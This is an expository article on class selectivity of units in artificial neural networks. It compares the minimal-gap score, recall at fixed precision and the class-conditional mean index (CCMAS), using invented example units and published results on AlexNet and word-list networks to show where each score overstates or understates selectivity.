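# Measuring how selective a neural unit is for a class, and how each measure can overstate it

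## Class selectivity and the counts behind it

The class selectivity of a unit in an artificial neural network is how well the unit's activity separates one class of inputs from all the others. For example, a unit in an image classifier is highly selective for buses if it becomes strongly active for every photograph of a bus and stays inactive for everything else. Researchers measure selectivity because networks are hard to interpret. A network usually spreads what it has learned over many units, but a unit that tracks one recognisable class gives researchers somewhere to start.

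Measuring selectivity began in neuroscience, where recordings from single brain cells revealed some that were highly selective. The best-known example in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, the abstract of a talk on such cells, is a neuron in the human hippocampus that responded to images of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Work on artificial networks has since produced several selectivity scores, which can give very different results for the same unit, and none has replaced the others. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which selects neurons in a model that handles both images and text, uses a standardised difference of means, a count of how often a neuron reaches the top 1% of its layer, and an entropy score over the whole distribution of responses.

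### Units, activations and classes

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation for a given network input. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron and gives one number per image. In a convolutional layer, a small filter runs over every part of the image and gives a map of numbers. An analyst then reduces the map to one number, usually its maximum or mean, and treats the filter as a single unit.

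A class is one of the categories that the network learns to tell apart. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, worked mainly with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as Monarch butterfly. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis on small networks, also discards misclassified inputs, arguing that only the activity behind correct answers shows how a network solves its task. This is reasonable, but it probably removes many of the images that are ambiguous between classes, so a unit could look less selective on the full dataset.

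Most units in this literature use one of two functions. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any sum z into a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, gives max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Sigmoid activations can come very close to zero, but ReLU activations are often exactly zero, which Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) described as "true zeros" in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. A ReLU unit is sparse if its weights and constant bring its sum below zero for most images, because its activation is then zero for those images.

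Sparse units, which are at zero for most inputs, are fairly common. Martin examined 9,547 units from 78 small networks, some with sigmoid and some with ReLU units, and found that 20% were at zero for over 90% of the inputs and 11% for 99% of them. Those shares exclude "dead" units, which were at zero for every input. A ReLU has a slope of zero wherever its output is zero, as *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) notes, so a unit gets no learning signal from an input that leaves it inactive. Large networks also have sparse units. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the unit that Gale and colleagues label fc6.1199 was at zero for 596,734 images, about 83% of the total.

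The two functions also differ in scale. A ReLU has no upper limit, so a gap of 0.5 between two activations could be large for one unit and small for another. Martin rescales each ReLU unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, which makes plots of different units comparable.

### Selectivity for a class, an item or a feature

Martin distinguishes three kinds of selectivity using an imaginary network that classifies thirty pictures, ten each of cats, dogs and mice. A unit that is strongly active for one picture of a cat and for nothing else is selective for an item. Its selectivity for the class "cat" is low, because it does not respond to the other nine cats. A unit that is active for all ten cats and for no dog or mouse is selective for the class. A unit that is active whenever a collar is visible, whether on a cat or a dog, is selective for a feature. No test of the classes will show that this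 unit responds to collars, because "collar" is not one of them.

Classes are easier to test than features because each picture belongs to exactly one class and the list of classes is complete. An investigator can therefore test a unit against every class and, if all the scores are low, conclude that it is not class-selective. Nobody can draw up a complete list of features, since brightness, pose, breed, fluffiness and combinations such as "outdoors with a collar" are all candidates. Features are also hard to label. Martin wonders whether the buckles and buttons in a dataset of tiny grey-scale clothing pictures are two features or one kind of fastener. Zhou and colleagues went furthest towards a full list with a labelled collection of about 1,200 visual concepts, but it covers only what its makers thought to include.

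The number of concepts tested can also change the score. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of neurons in models for tabular data, defines a neuron's selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of a total over all the concepts tested. Testing fewer concepts therefore tends to give higher values, as the paper points out.

A unit with a low class score may still be meaningful, because it may respond to a feature such as a collar rather than to a class. Responding to a feature can also give a unit a middling class score. The images that most strongly activate fc6.1199 are nearly all Monarch butterflies, but Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that occur more often in those butterflies than in other classes.

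### Selectively high and selectively low

A unit can also single out a class by being less active for it. Martin calls a unit ON for a class when that class has higher activations than the others, and OFF when it has lower ones. A unit can be ON for one class and OFF for another. With four classes, for example, a unit's activations might be near 1 for class D, near 0 for class A and in the middle for the other two. "ON for D" and "OFF for A" are then both true, but each is an incomplete description of the unit.

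Most studies count only ON units. In 2016, Bowers and colleagues trained networks to recall lists of words and counted both kinds, finding 29 units that were ON for a letter and four that were OFF. They then removed the OFF units one at a time. Removing two of them had no effect. Removing either of the other two made the network fail on every word that lacked that unit's letter and on none that contained it, which suggests that the network relied on the unit's high activity to recall words without the letter.

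The number of OFF units found depends heavily on the score. When Martin tested the small networks for both kinds, the share of units classed as OFF ranged from 11% to 80% across four scores. The 80% came from a score based on class means, which gives the maximum OFF score to any class with no activity, and a sparse unit may have several such classes. Neuroscience methods also differ on whether to count cells that respond by becoming less active. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding brain cells whose activity is related to an animal's behaviour, does not count a cell as selective for running speed if the cell is less active when the animal runs fast. Another method without that rule picked 72 cells that INTENSE did not, and 45 of them were less active when the animal ran fast.

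Selectivity without a further label means ON selectivity.

### The two-by-two table

Every definition that follows comes from sorting inputs into four groups. Given a unit, a target class (the class for which the unit is being scored) and an activation threshold, each input is either in the target class or outside it, and its activation is either above the threshold or not.

| | In the target class | Outside the target class |
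|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | hits (H) | false alarms (F) |
| At or below the threshold | misses (M) | correct rejections (C) |

The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is H / (H + M), the share of the target class above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is F / (F + C), the share of all other inputs above the threshold, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is H / (H + F), the share of inputs above the threshold that belong to the target class. The false discovery proportion, F / (H + F), is 1 minus precision. The base rate is the target class's share of all inputs, (H + M) / (H + M + F + C).

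The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each stay within one column of the table. Precision mixes the two columns, and so it depends on how large the columns are. With hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

If there are ten classes of equal size, b is 0.1, and a unit with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a precision of 0.5. If there are a thousand, b is 0.001 and the same unit's precision falls below 0.01. Its hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed, but there are now far more non-members for each member, and so more false alarms for each hit.

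For unit fc6.1199, Gale and colleagues set a threshold that only the 60 most strongly activating images exceeded. Of these, 59 were Monarch butterflies, out of 1,241 in the data. So H is 59, M is 1,182, F is 1, and C is the remaining images, a little over 720,000. The precision is 59/60, or 0.98. The hit rate is 59/1,241, just under 0.05. The false-alarm rate is about one in 720,000.

Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of .02 at this threshold, but that figure is 1/60, the false discovery proportion. Their own methods section defines the false-alarm rate in the usual way. They also report false-alarm rates above 99% for other thresholds, again meaning that over 99% of the images above the threshold were not of the target class, rather than that over 99% of all other images were above it. Martin makes a similar slip in one passage, describing specificity as the share of other-class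 items with high activation, although the formula later in the thesis is the standard one.

### When a score overstates

A score can overstate selectivity only relative to some standard. Martin proposes that a good measure should give a high score only if the unit has both high sensitivity and high specificity for the class. In terms of the table, there must be a threshold that most of the target class exceeds and little else does. A score overstates selectivity when it is high but no such threshold exists. If a sparse unit has zero activation for most of the class, as it does for other images, no threshold can separate most of the class from the rest. The unit then cannot be highly selective for that class, even if the few images that activate it all belong to it.

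The standard sets no minimum distance between the class and the rest, so a tiny gap is enough. It also leaves "little else" open to two readings. Martin's version uses the false-alarm rate, the share of images outside the class that activate the unit above the threshold. Another reading uses precision, the share of images above the threshold that belong to the class. When the base rate is low, a unit can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision. In the AlexNet data, a false-alarm rate of 1% amounts to some 7,200 images, compared with at most 1,241 butterflies. The false-alarm rate suits comparisons between datasets with different numbers of classes, because it does not depend on the base rate. Precision is more useful to someone who sees the unit active and wants to know whether a butterfly is present.

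Gale and colleagues face the same problem in deciding when to call a unit an "object detector", and they concede that this is partly a question of terminology. A strict definition could require perfect recall and specificity. They also outline a milder test, in which hits must outnumber both misses and false alarms at some threshold. The hit rate and precision must then both exceed one half, and with a thousand classes that precision is hard to reach.

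An investigator who wants to know only what drives a unit hardest could also reject the two-part standard and care about precision alone. For that purpose, a hit rate of 5% is no defect. Physiologists have long asked this question, characterising visual cells by the stimuli that excite them most, and it is still asked of artificial neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) illustrates neurons in language and vision models with the five inputs that activate each most strongly, but cautions that so small a sample is not evidence on its own. Knowing which inputs excite a unit most does not justify a claim about the whole class. The images that activate fc6.1199 most strongly are butterflies, but the claim that it detects butterflies would also have to hold for the other 1,182 butterfly images, and 72 of those left the unit at exactly zero.

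The two-part standard is the right one for class selectivity, because the property concerns the whole class and everything outside it.

### Five example units

A jitterplot shows all the activations of one unit. Each input is a point, placed horizontally by its activation and vertically at random so that points with similar activations don't hide one another. The target class has its own marker. In the jitterplot of fc6.1199, the butterflies are spread across the entire range, from 0 to the maximum of 95.

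Such plots can also reveal structure that a score for one class against the rest would miss. Martin reproduces one that Berkeley and colleagues published in 1995, for a network that classified logic problems. The points fall into four separate bands, three of which each correspond to a different logical connective. A score for the highest band alone would miss the other two connectives.

Invented units can isolate complications that usually occur together in real ones. The five below use the same arrangement as Gale and colleagues' invented units, with ten classes of 100 images each. The target class is A, which has a base rate of 0.1.

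| Unit | The 100 images of class A | The 900 other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one at 1, ninety-nine at 0 | all at 0 |
| 2 | ten at 1, ninety at 0.1 | all at 0.1 |
| 3 | all at 1 | ten from each class (90 in all) at 1, 810 at 0 |
| 4 | all at 0.51 | all at 0.50 |
| 5 | all at 1 | all 100 of class B at 1, 800 at 0 |

The jitterplot of Unit 1 has a dense vertical column of 999 points at the left edge and a single A marker at the right edge. The other 99 A markers are in the column, mixed in with the other points. Such extreme sparseness does occur. Martin found a ReLU unit that was active for only one of thousands of images of handwritten digits.

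Unit 2 looks similar to Unit 1, but none of its activations is zero. Its crowded column is at 0.1 and contains 90 A markers, and ten A markers stand alone at the right. Comparing the two units therefore helps to show whether a score depends on exact zeros or on the small number of strongly active images.

In Unit 3, all 100 points from class A have moved to the right edge. The column there also holds 10 points from each of the other nine classes, for a total of 190.

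The plot of Unit 4 shows two thin columns almost touching in the middle, with nothing on either side. Every A marker is in the right-hand column and every other point is in the left-hand one, so the unit separates the A images from the rest without error. The columns are so close together that a reader glancing at the plot might see a single stripe and conclude that the unit hardly distinguishes anything.

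All of Unit 5's points fall in two columns at opposite edges of the plot. The right-hand column holds 200 points, half from A and half from B. A unit might look like this if it responded to a feature that every image in two classes has and no other image has, such as a collar, if all the cats and dogs in Martin's example wore one. Swapping the labels A and B would leave the plot unchanged, so nothing in the activations identifies A, rather than B, as the target.

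## The smallest gap between one class and the rest

On a jitterplot, minimal-gap selectivity is the width of the empty strip between the target class and all the other inputs. To compute it for class A, take the lowest activation of any input in A and subtract the highest activation of any input outside A. If the result is negative, the two groups overlap and the score is 0:

minimal-gap selectivity = max(0, lowest activation in A − highest activation outside A).

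The analyst repeats this for every class and takes the highest score as the unit's score. At most one class can score above 0, because two separate classes cannot both have all their activations above those of every other input. If activations run from 0 to 1, so does the score, and it reaches 1 only when every input in A produces an activation of 1 and every other input produces 0. Martin calls the measure B-sel, after the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, whose group introduced it.

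| Unit | Lowest activation in A | Highest activation outside A | Minimal-gap selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The OFF version swaps the two groups, subtracting the highest activation in A from the lowest activation outside A. One of Martin's sigmoid units had the maximum OFF score of 1, because its activation was 0 for every picture of one type of clothing and 1 for every other picture. The OFF algorithm printed in the thesis subtracts in the wrong order, which would make every score negative. Bowers's group gave OFF units negative scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, but Martin made both kinds of score positive so that they would not cancel out in an average.

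### The search for localist units

Bowers's group wanted to find localist units, each of which stands for one thing, such as a word. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The brain's equivalent of a localist unit is a "grandmother cell", named after an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

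*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), by Bowers and three colleagues, argues that short-term memory favours localist codes because distributed patterns become ambiguous when several are active at once. Suppose a network has four units and codes CAT with units 1 and 2, DOG with 3 and 4, PIG with 1 and 3, and HEN with 2 and 4. CAT and DOG together activate all four units, but so do PIG and HEN, so the active units don't show which pair is being remembered. This is called the superposition catastrophe. Giving each word its own unit avoids it, as the University of Bristol explains in a summary of the research.

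The networks with 29 ON and four OFF letter units come from a follow-up study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015; in print 2016). The networks were recurrent, meaning that their hidden units feed activity back to one another, which lets the network hold a list in memory. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, which allows 1,000 possible words. The networks had 200 sigmoid hidden units and learned either single words or lists of up to nine, from a vocabulary of 30 or 300 words. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues then presented all 1,000 words one at a time and measured, for each unit and each letter, the gap between words with the letter and words without it.

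Selective units appeared only in the network that had learned lists from the larger vocabulary. Unit 18 in that network had one band of activations near 1 for words containing K and another near 0 for all other words. Its score was 0.73 rather than near 1 because the score depends only on the least active word with a K and the most active word without one.

Martin accepts that such units are highly selective but disputes that they are localist. A highly selective unit can still be part of a distributed code if other units help represent the same letter. Ten of the 33 selective units in the word-list network were selective for a letter that another unit already covered. The minimal gap can establish that one unit separates a class, but showing that the code is localist would also require examining the rest of the network, for example its connection weights.

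### Where to draw the line

The 2014 paper counted a unit as localist if its score was above 0.5, and later studies used looser cut-offs. Bowers and colleagues reported results at 0.1 and 0.5. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, used 0.5 and repeated their count at 0.4 and 0.3. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used cut-offs as low as 0.05. In their 2020 AlexNet study, Gale and colleagues set no minimum and counted a unit as localist for a class if all its activations for that class were higher than all the others. By that definition Unit 4 is localist, although it misses even the 0.05 cut-off.

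Martin objects that no theory supports any of these values and that the changes make it hard to compare studies, even from the same laboratory. The scores of the 9,547 units in the thesis also have no natural boundary that divides them into two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap above 0.5 is wider than the spread of the target class and the spread of the other inputs combined, but this does not show that a unit at 0.51 works differently from one at 0.49.

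The cut-off has a large effect on the count. In the word-list network, 33 units pass at 0.1 but only 14 at 0.5. Five repeat runs averaged 23.8 and 12.4 units at the same cut-offs. The comparison between training conditions is much more robust, since localist units appeared in only one of the four conditions in the repeat runs too. An arbitrary cut-off matters little when a comparison comes out the same at several values, but saying that a network "has 14 localist units" means little without stating the cut-off. Zero is the only cut-off with a plain meaning, because any score above it shows that some threshold separates the class perfectly from the rest.

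### One stray image

The measure's main fault is that it understates selectivity. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for all 100 images of class A and 0 for the 900 others, so its score is 1. If its activation for one of those 900 images rises to 1, the score drops to 0. The unit is still highly selective by ordinary standards, with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 900. A single class A image with an activation of 0 would also lower the score to 0. In either case, Unit 4, with its gap of 0.01, would rank above this almost perfect unit.

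This produces a floor effect, in which units that differ greatly in selectivity all receive the lowest possible score. About 70% of Martin's 9,547 units scored 0. One of them came from a network trained on pictures of clothing. Every image of one class activated it above a certain threshold, but so did about 26% of the other images. Another was the unit that was active for a single handwritten digit. The minimal gap is 0 for both, although the first unit is moderately selective and the second is hardly selective at all.

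The floor can also leave a research question unanswered. Vankov and Bowers tested whether networks learn localist codes when inputs and outputs are paired arbitrarily. They trained networks on random pairs of patterns under 36 conditions, varying network size, training set size and other factors. For each unit, they measured the gap between one input and all the rest. No unit in any condition passed even the 0.3 cut-off. This is good evidence that localist units did not develop, but Martin points out that it leaves open whether arbitrary pairings make units somewhat more or less selective. A later experiment in the same paper did find localist units, in networks that learned to give the same output for several photographs of faces.

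One image can decide the score, so the score depends heavily on which images are included. Discarding misclassified images, as Martin and Gale and colleagues do, can raise a score from 0 to a positive value if the images that caused the 0 are among those discarded.

The measure is more useful at the upper end of the scale. Martin closely examined three units that each separated one class perfectly, with gaps of 0.93, 0.60 and less than 0.01. The other three scores in the thesis all rounded to 1.0 for each unit, so they do not distinguish the wide separation from the barely visible one.

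### Scale and the number of inputs

A positive score always means that the unit separates the class from the rest on the inputs tested, but the measure can still overstate how wide the separation is or suggest that it would hold for other inputs.

The width of the gap depends on the scale of the activations. Unit 4 has activations of 0.50 and 0.51, and a score of 0.01. Dividing every activation by the unit's maximum raises the score to about 0.02, and rescaling the activations to run from 0 to 1 raises it to 1. All three versions put the images in the same order and separate them equally well. Rescaling can therefore change a raw difference between two activations, although Martin writes that rescaling ReLU activations to run from 0 to 1 has no effect on selectivity scores. Without rescaling, a unit like fc6.1199 could pass the strictest cut-off with a gap of just over 0.5% of its range.

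Adding inputs can lower the minimum for the class or raise the maximum for the rest, but never the reverse. On a fixed scale, more inputs can therefore only narrow the gap or leave it unchanged. Martin's results fit this pattern. The smallest dataset had 150 iris flowers in three species, and 2,800 of the 4,194 units trained on it (67%) had a gap. For handwritten digits and for clothing, each with up to 10,000 test images, 6 of 3,529 units and 6 of 1,824 units had one. But the iris task was also much easier, with an average accuracy of 98%, so the number of inputs is probably only part of the reason.

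The 2018 experiments by Gale and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they used artificial patterns whose structure the researchers controlled. Gale and colleagues also found more localist units when there were fewer examples per class. They suggest that a small class makes it efficient for the network to learn a shortcut, such as a feature that all its members share. But having fewer examples would also raise the count on its own, because the smallest gap tends to be larger when it is measured over fewer examples. Since each network trained on its own set of examples, the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

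Luck is a much weaker explanation for these gaps. The standard dataset in those experiments had 500 patterns in ten classes of 50. If a unit ranked the patterns at random, the chance that one particular class would take the top 50 places is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose 50 patterns from 500, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰ (the paper prints a figure ten times smaller). With 15 inputs in three classes of five, however, the chance for a given class is 1 in 3,003, and the chance for any of the three is about 1 in 1,000. A layer of 1,000 such units would contain, on average, one that perfectly separated a class by luck.

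Even this calculation assumes every order is equally likely. The true chance may be higher, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in an untrained network. However, Vankov and Bowers found no unit above 0.1 in their networks before training.

A gap can also disappear when someone tests a new input. Gale and colleagues give the example of the Jennifer Aniston neuron, which researchers tested with only about 100 images. They cite an estimate that another 50 to 150 images would also have activated it. The word-list networks avoid this problem because the 1,000 test words were all the words possible in their small language. No set of photographs can be complete, so a gap between classes of photographs holds only for the images tested.

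### Recall at a fixed precision

Recall at perfect precision gives partial credit to units that the minimal gap scores at 0. In the AlexNet study, Gale and colleagues take the class of the image that activates a unit most, count the images of that class that activate the unit more than any image from another class does, and divide by the number of images in the class. This is the highest hit rate the unit can reach without false alarms. A score of 1 means that the unit is localist, in the sense that some gap, however small, separates the class from the rest.

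Unit 1 scores 0.01, because one of the 100 A images activates it more than any other image does, and Unit 2 scores 0.10. Unit 4 scores 1 because the measure uses only the order of the activations, not the distances between them, so rescaling the activations cannot change the score. Units 3 and 5 score 0 because images from other classes tie with A images for the highest activation. Any unit whose highest activation is not tied with another class scores at least 1 divided by the class size, which is Unit 1's score, so a low positive score means very little.

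Recall at perfect precision gives a unit partial credit when it misses some images, but not when it has false alarms. If the ideal unit's response to one A image falls to 0, this recall drops only from 1 to 0.99. If its response to one image from another class rises to 1, the recall drops to 0, as does the minimal gap.

Recall at 95% precision is less strict. It is the highest hit rate at any threshold where at least 95% of the images above the threshold belong to the class. Gale and colleagues describe this as allowing 5% false alarms, by which they again mean the false discovery proportion. The ideal unit with one stray image at 1 scores 1 again, because its precision is 100/101. It would still score 1 with five strays, but a sixth would lower its precision to 100/106, or about 94%, and its score to 0. The five example units score the same as they did at perfect precision. Unit 3 has 90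 strays, far too many for the looser requirement to raise its score.

The false-alarm rate this tolerance allows depends on the base rate. In the example data, five strays among 900 images give a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. In the AlexNet data, a unit that was active for all 1,241 Monarch butterflies could have at most 65 strays among about 720,000 other images, a rate of about 0.009%. The real unit fc6.1199 meets the 95% condition at its 60-image threshold, so it scores at least 0.048.

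## The difference between class means

Averaging over a class keeps one stray image from deciding a unit's score. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, is the mean activation for the target class minus the mean for all other inputs, divided by the sum of the two means:

CCMAS = (mean of A − mean of the rest) / (mean of A + mean of the rest).

The ideal unit with one stray image at 1 has a minimal gap of 0, but its CCMAS is 0.998.

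The division also removes the effect of scale. Doubling every activation doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the score stays the same. Rescaling a ReLU unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't change its CCMAS, as long as the lowest activation was already 0.

When activations cannot be negative, a unit's score for any one class lies between −1 and 1. The unit's overall score is normally its score for the class with the highest mean activation. That mean cannot be lower than the mean for the other classes, so the overall score lies between 0 and 1.

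### Versions of the formula

Neuroscientists used indices of this kind to compare brain cells long before anyone applied them to artificial networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, drew on that work, including a 1982 study of direction-selective cells in the visual cortex of macaques. They scored units in three image classifiers and used the scores to test whether selective units matter more to a network's accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, chose the same index partly because it is differentiable, so they could raise or lower it during training. Gale and colleagues call the index CCMAS, while Martin calls it CCMA.

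For a convolutional filter, both papers first average the whole map into one number per image. Leavitt and Morcos specify that they do this after the activation function, which turns negative sums into zeros. Averaging gives little weight to a strong response in one small spot. Suppose a map has 100 positions, and every A image produces a 10 at one position and 0 at the other 99, while every other image produces 0.1 at all of them. Each map then averages 0.1, so CCMAS is 0. CCMAS would be 0.98 if it used the maximum of each map instead of the mean.

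Morcos and colleagues describe the mean for the rest as the mean activity "across all other classes", and Leavitt and Morcos describe it as the mean response to the remaining classes. Either phrase could refer to an average over images or an average of the class means. Gale and colleagues and Martin average over images. The two averages are equal if the classes are the same size, but otherwise they can give very different scores. Suppose class A has a mean of 1, and the rest consists of 900 images of class B at 0 and 100 images of class C at 1. Averaging over images gives the rest a mean of 0.1 and A a score of 0.82, while averaging the class means gives 0.5 and 0.33.

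Class size can determine which class a unit appears to prefer. For Martin's sigmoid unit that was inactive for only one type of clothing, the other nine classes all had a mean activation of 1. The largest of the nine received the highest score, 0.07, because leaving out a large class makes the inactive class a bigger share of the remaining data. Weighting the other classes' means equally would have given all nine a score of about 0.06.

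The papers also handle dead units differently. A dead unit has a mean of 0 for every class, which makes the fraction 0/0. Morcos and colleagues count its score as 0. Leavitt and Morcos add 10⁻⁷ to the denominator, which gives the same result and barely affects other units. Unit 1, whose mean for class A is only 0.01, would still score 0.99999. Adding 0.1 instead would lower Unit 1's score to 0.09 and Unit 3's only from 0.82 to 0.75, but the score would then depend on the scale of the activations.

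### Reading the score as a ratio

A score of s means the mean of A is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times the mean of the rest. A score of 0.33 is a ratio of 2 to 1, 0.5 is 3 to 1, and 0.8 is 9 to 1. Martin, following a neuroscience study by Tsao and colleagues, gives 10 to 1 for 0.8 and 100 to 1 for 0.98, but the exact ratios are 9 and 99. Near the top of the scale, a small increase in the score corresponds to a large increase in the ratio. An increase from 0 to 0.05 raises the ratio from 1 to about 1.1, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it from 19 to 39.

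| Unit | Mean of A | Mean of the rest | Ratio | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | no limit | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.80 |

Unit 1, which is active for a single image, has the highest score, and Unit 4, the only one that separates A perfectly, has the lowest.

### One active image is enough

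If a unit is active only for images of class A, its mean activation for the remaining images is 0. The formula then divides the mean for A by itself, so the score is exactly 1, no matter how many images of A activate the unit or how strongly. Morcos and colleagues say that a score of 1 means a unit "was only active for inputs of a single class". This is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the unit is active for most of that class.

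Gale and colleagues illustrate this with two invented units that both score 1. One is active for a single image, and the other for every image of one class and no others. This also happens in trained networks, where Martin's unit that was active for only one handwritten digit scored 1.

The inflation doesn't require the rest to be completely inactive. Suppose a unit is either at 0 or at one fixed level, with a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f. The level cancels out, leaving

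CCMAS = (h − f) / (h + f).

The score depends only on the ratio of the hit rate h to the false-alarm rate f. Unit 3 has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and scores 0.82. A unit with a hit rate of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 gets the same score, although it misses 99% of the class.

For such a unit, CCMAS is also a rescaled precision. If half of all images belonged to the target class, the unit's precision would be h / (h + f), and CCMAS is twice that number minus 1. CCMAS therefore stays the same when a lower base rate reduces the unit's actual precision.

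High scores are hard to avoid when there are many classes. If K classes are the same size and a unit is equally active for one image from each of m classes, its score for each of those m classes is (K − m)/(K + m − 2). With a thousand classes and ten active images, all from different classes, the score is 0.98. No unit with only ten active images could score lower on this data, because any unevenness in how active the images make it, or in how they are spread across classes, raises the highest class mean relative to the rest.

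The same formula applies when a unit is equally active for every image in m classes. Unit 5 is the case with two classes out of ten. A unit that responded equally to 50 classes out of a thousand would score 0.91 for each of them, so a unit can score equally high for many classes. Gale and colleagues found that, in AlexNet's second fully connected layer, the average score was 0.848 for a unit's highest-scoring class and 0.831 for its second highest.

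This dependence on the number of classes makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to no others scores 0.33 with three classes and 0.80 with ten. This may help explain why Martin's networks averaged 0.81 on the ten handwritten digits and only 0.76 on the three iris species, even though perfect separation was far more common among the iris units.

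Small samples can also inflate the scores of sparse units. Leavitt and Morcos used the whole test set for their reported results, but during training they computed the index on each minibatch, the small group of images processed before each weight update. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) follows the same procedure. Consider a unit that is active for a random 1% of images, regardless of class. In a batch of 100, it will be active for exactly one image about 37% of the time, and its score will then be 1 (or very nearly 1, with the small constant).

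It is harder to establish how much sparseness inflates the scores of real units, because ReLU units could also be more selective. In Martin's single-layer networks, the average CCMAS was 0.64 for sigmoid units and 0.91 for ReLU units, but the average minimal gap was also larger for the ReLU units, at 0.21 compared with 0.11, so some of the difference in CCMAS probably reflects greater selectivity. The four-layer ReLU networks are stronger evidence of inflation, because their average CCMAS was 0.83 even though their average gap was only 0.09, slightly below that of the sigmoid networks.

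Gale and colleagues compared seven filters in VGG-16, another image classifier, that earlier researchers had labelled bus detectors. They tested the filters on 100,000 images, of which 300 showed buses. The sparsest filter was active for 22% of the images without buses, while the other six were active for 38% to 71%. Its mean activation was 54.0 for buses and 5.9 for everything else, which gave it a CCMAS of 0.80, the second highest of the seven. But only 8 of its 100 highest activations were for buses, the fewest of any of the filters. Seven filters are too few to establish a trend, but this one is a clear case of a high ratio of means with few buses among the highest activations.

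### The same means from different activations

Two units can have the same class means and differ greatly in how well they separate the class. Suppose one unit is at 0.5 for every image of class A and at 0.1 for every other image. A second unit is at 1 for half of the A images and a tenth of the others, and at 0 for the rest. Both units have means of 0.5 and 0.1, so both have a CCMAS of 0.67. The first unit separates the class perfectly, but the only useful threshold on the second misses half of the A images and has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

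A standardised difference of means, such as the one in *FearCaut-Qwen*, would distinguish these two units because it divides by the spread of the activations, whereas CCMAS divides by the size of the means. In AlexNet, unit fc6.1199 has a CCMAS of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies despite the wide spread of its butterfly activations.

CCMAS can be misleading for sparse units because a class mean combines how many images activate the unit with how strongly they activate it. A class in which 10% of the images have an activation of 1 and the rest have 0 has the same mean as a class in which every image has an activation of 0.1. Martin suggests instead that CCMAS may be unreliable for these units because comparisons of means often assume normally distributed data, and sparse activations are far from normal. That assumption matters for some significance tests, but CCMAS is not a test, and a mean is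 a valid summary of any set of activations.

### The effect of a baseline

Adding a positive constant c to every activation leaves the difference between the means unchanged but increases their sum by 2c, so the score falls. Unit 4 scores 0.01 because its activations of 0.51 and 0.50 are both far above zero. Subtracting 0.50 from all of them would put A at 0.01 and the rest at 0, and the score would be 1. Subtracting 0.1 from Unit 2's activations would raise its score from 0.31 to 1. Neither change would alter the order of the images or the distances between their activations.

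CCMAS can understate selectivity as well as overstate it. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that was highly active for all ten classes but 0.1 higher for one of them. Its CCMAS was 0.06, although its most active images all came from that class. The score can also be low when a unit carries information about many classes, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose ten classes produce activations of exactly 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The activation identifies the class of every image, but the other nine classes average 0.5, so the unit scores only 0.33.

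A shift in baseline could partly explain one of Morcos and colleagues' findings. They compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales each unit's incoming sums. A large fraction of filters had a high index without batch normalisation, and the index was substantially lower with it, although the filters' activations then carried more information about class overall. Morcos and colleagues infer that batch normalisation discourages filters that concentrate their information on one class. This is plausible, but recentring could also lower the index by leaving fewer images with zero activation, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the index alone. Their finding that the index rises with depth is better supported, because the last layer of Martin's four-layer networks averaged higher than the first on all four scores.

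### Selectively low activity

Martin also used CCMAS to look for OFF units. A class with a lower mean than the rest has a negative score, and Martin took its absolute value. If the class has a mean of 0 and the rest has a mean of m, the score is (0 − m)/(0 + m) = −1, whose absolute value is 1. A unit therefore gets the maximum OFF score if it is inactive for just one class, but it gets the maximum ON score only if it is inactive for every other class.

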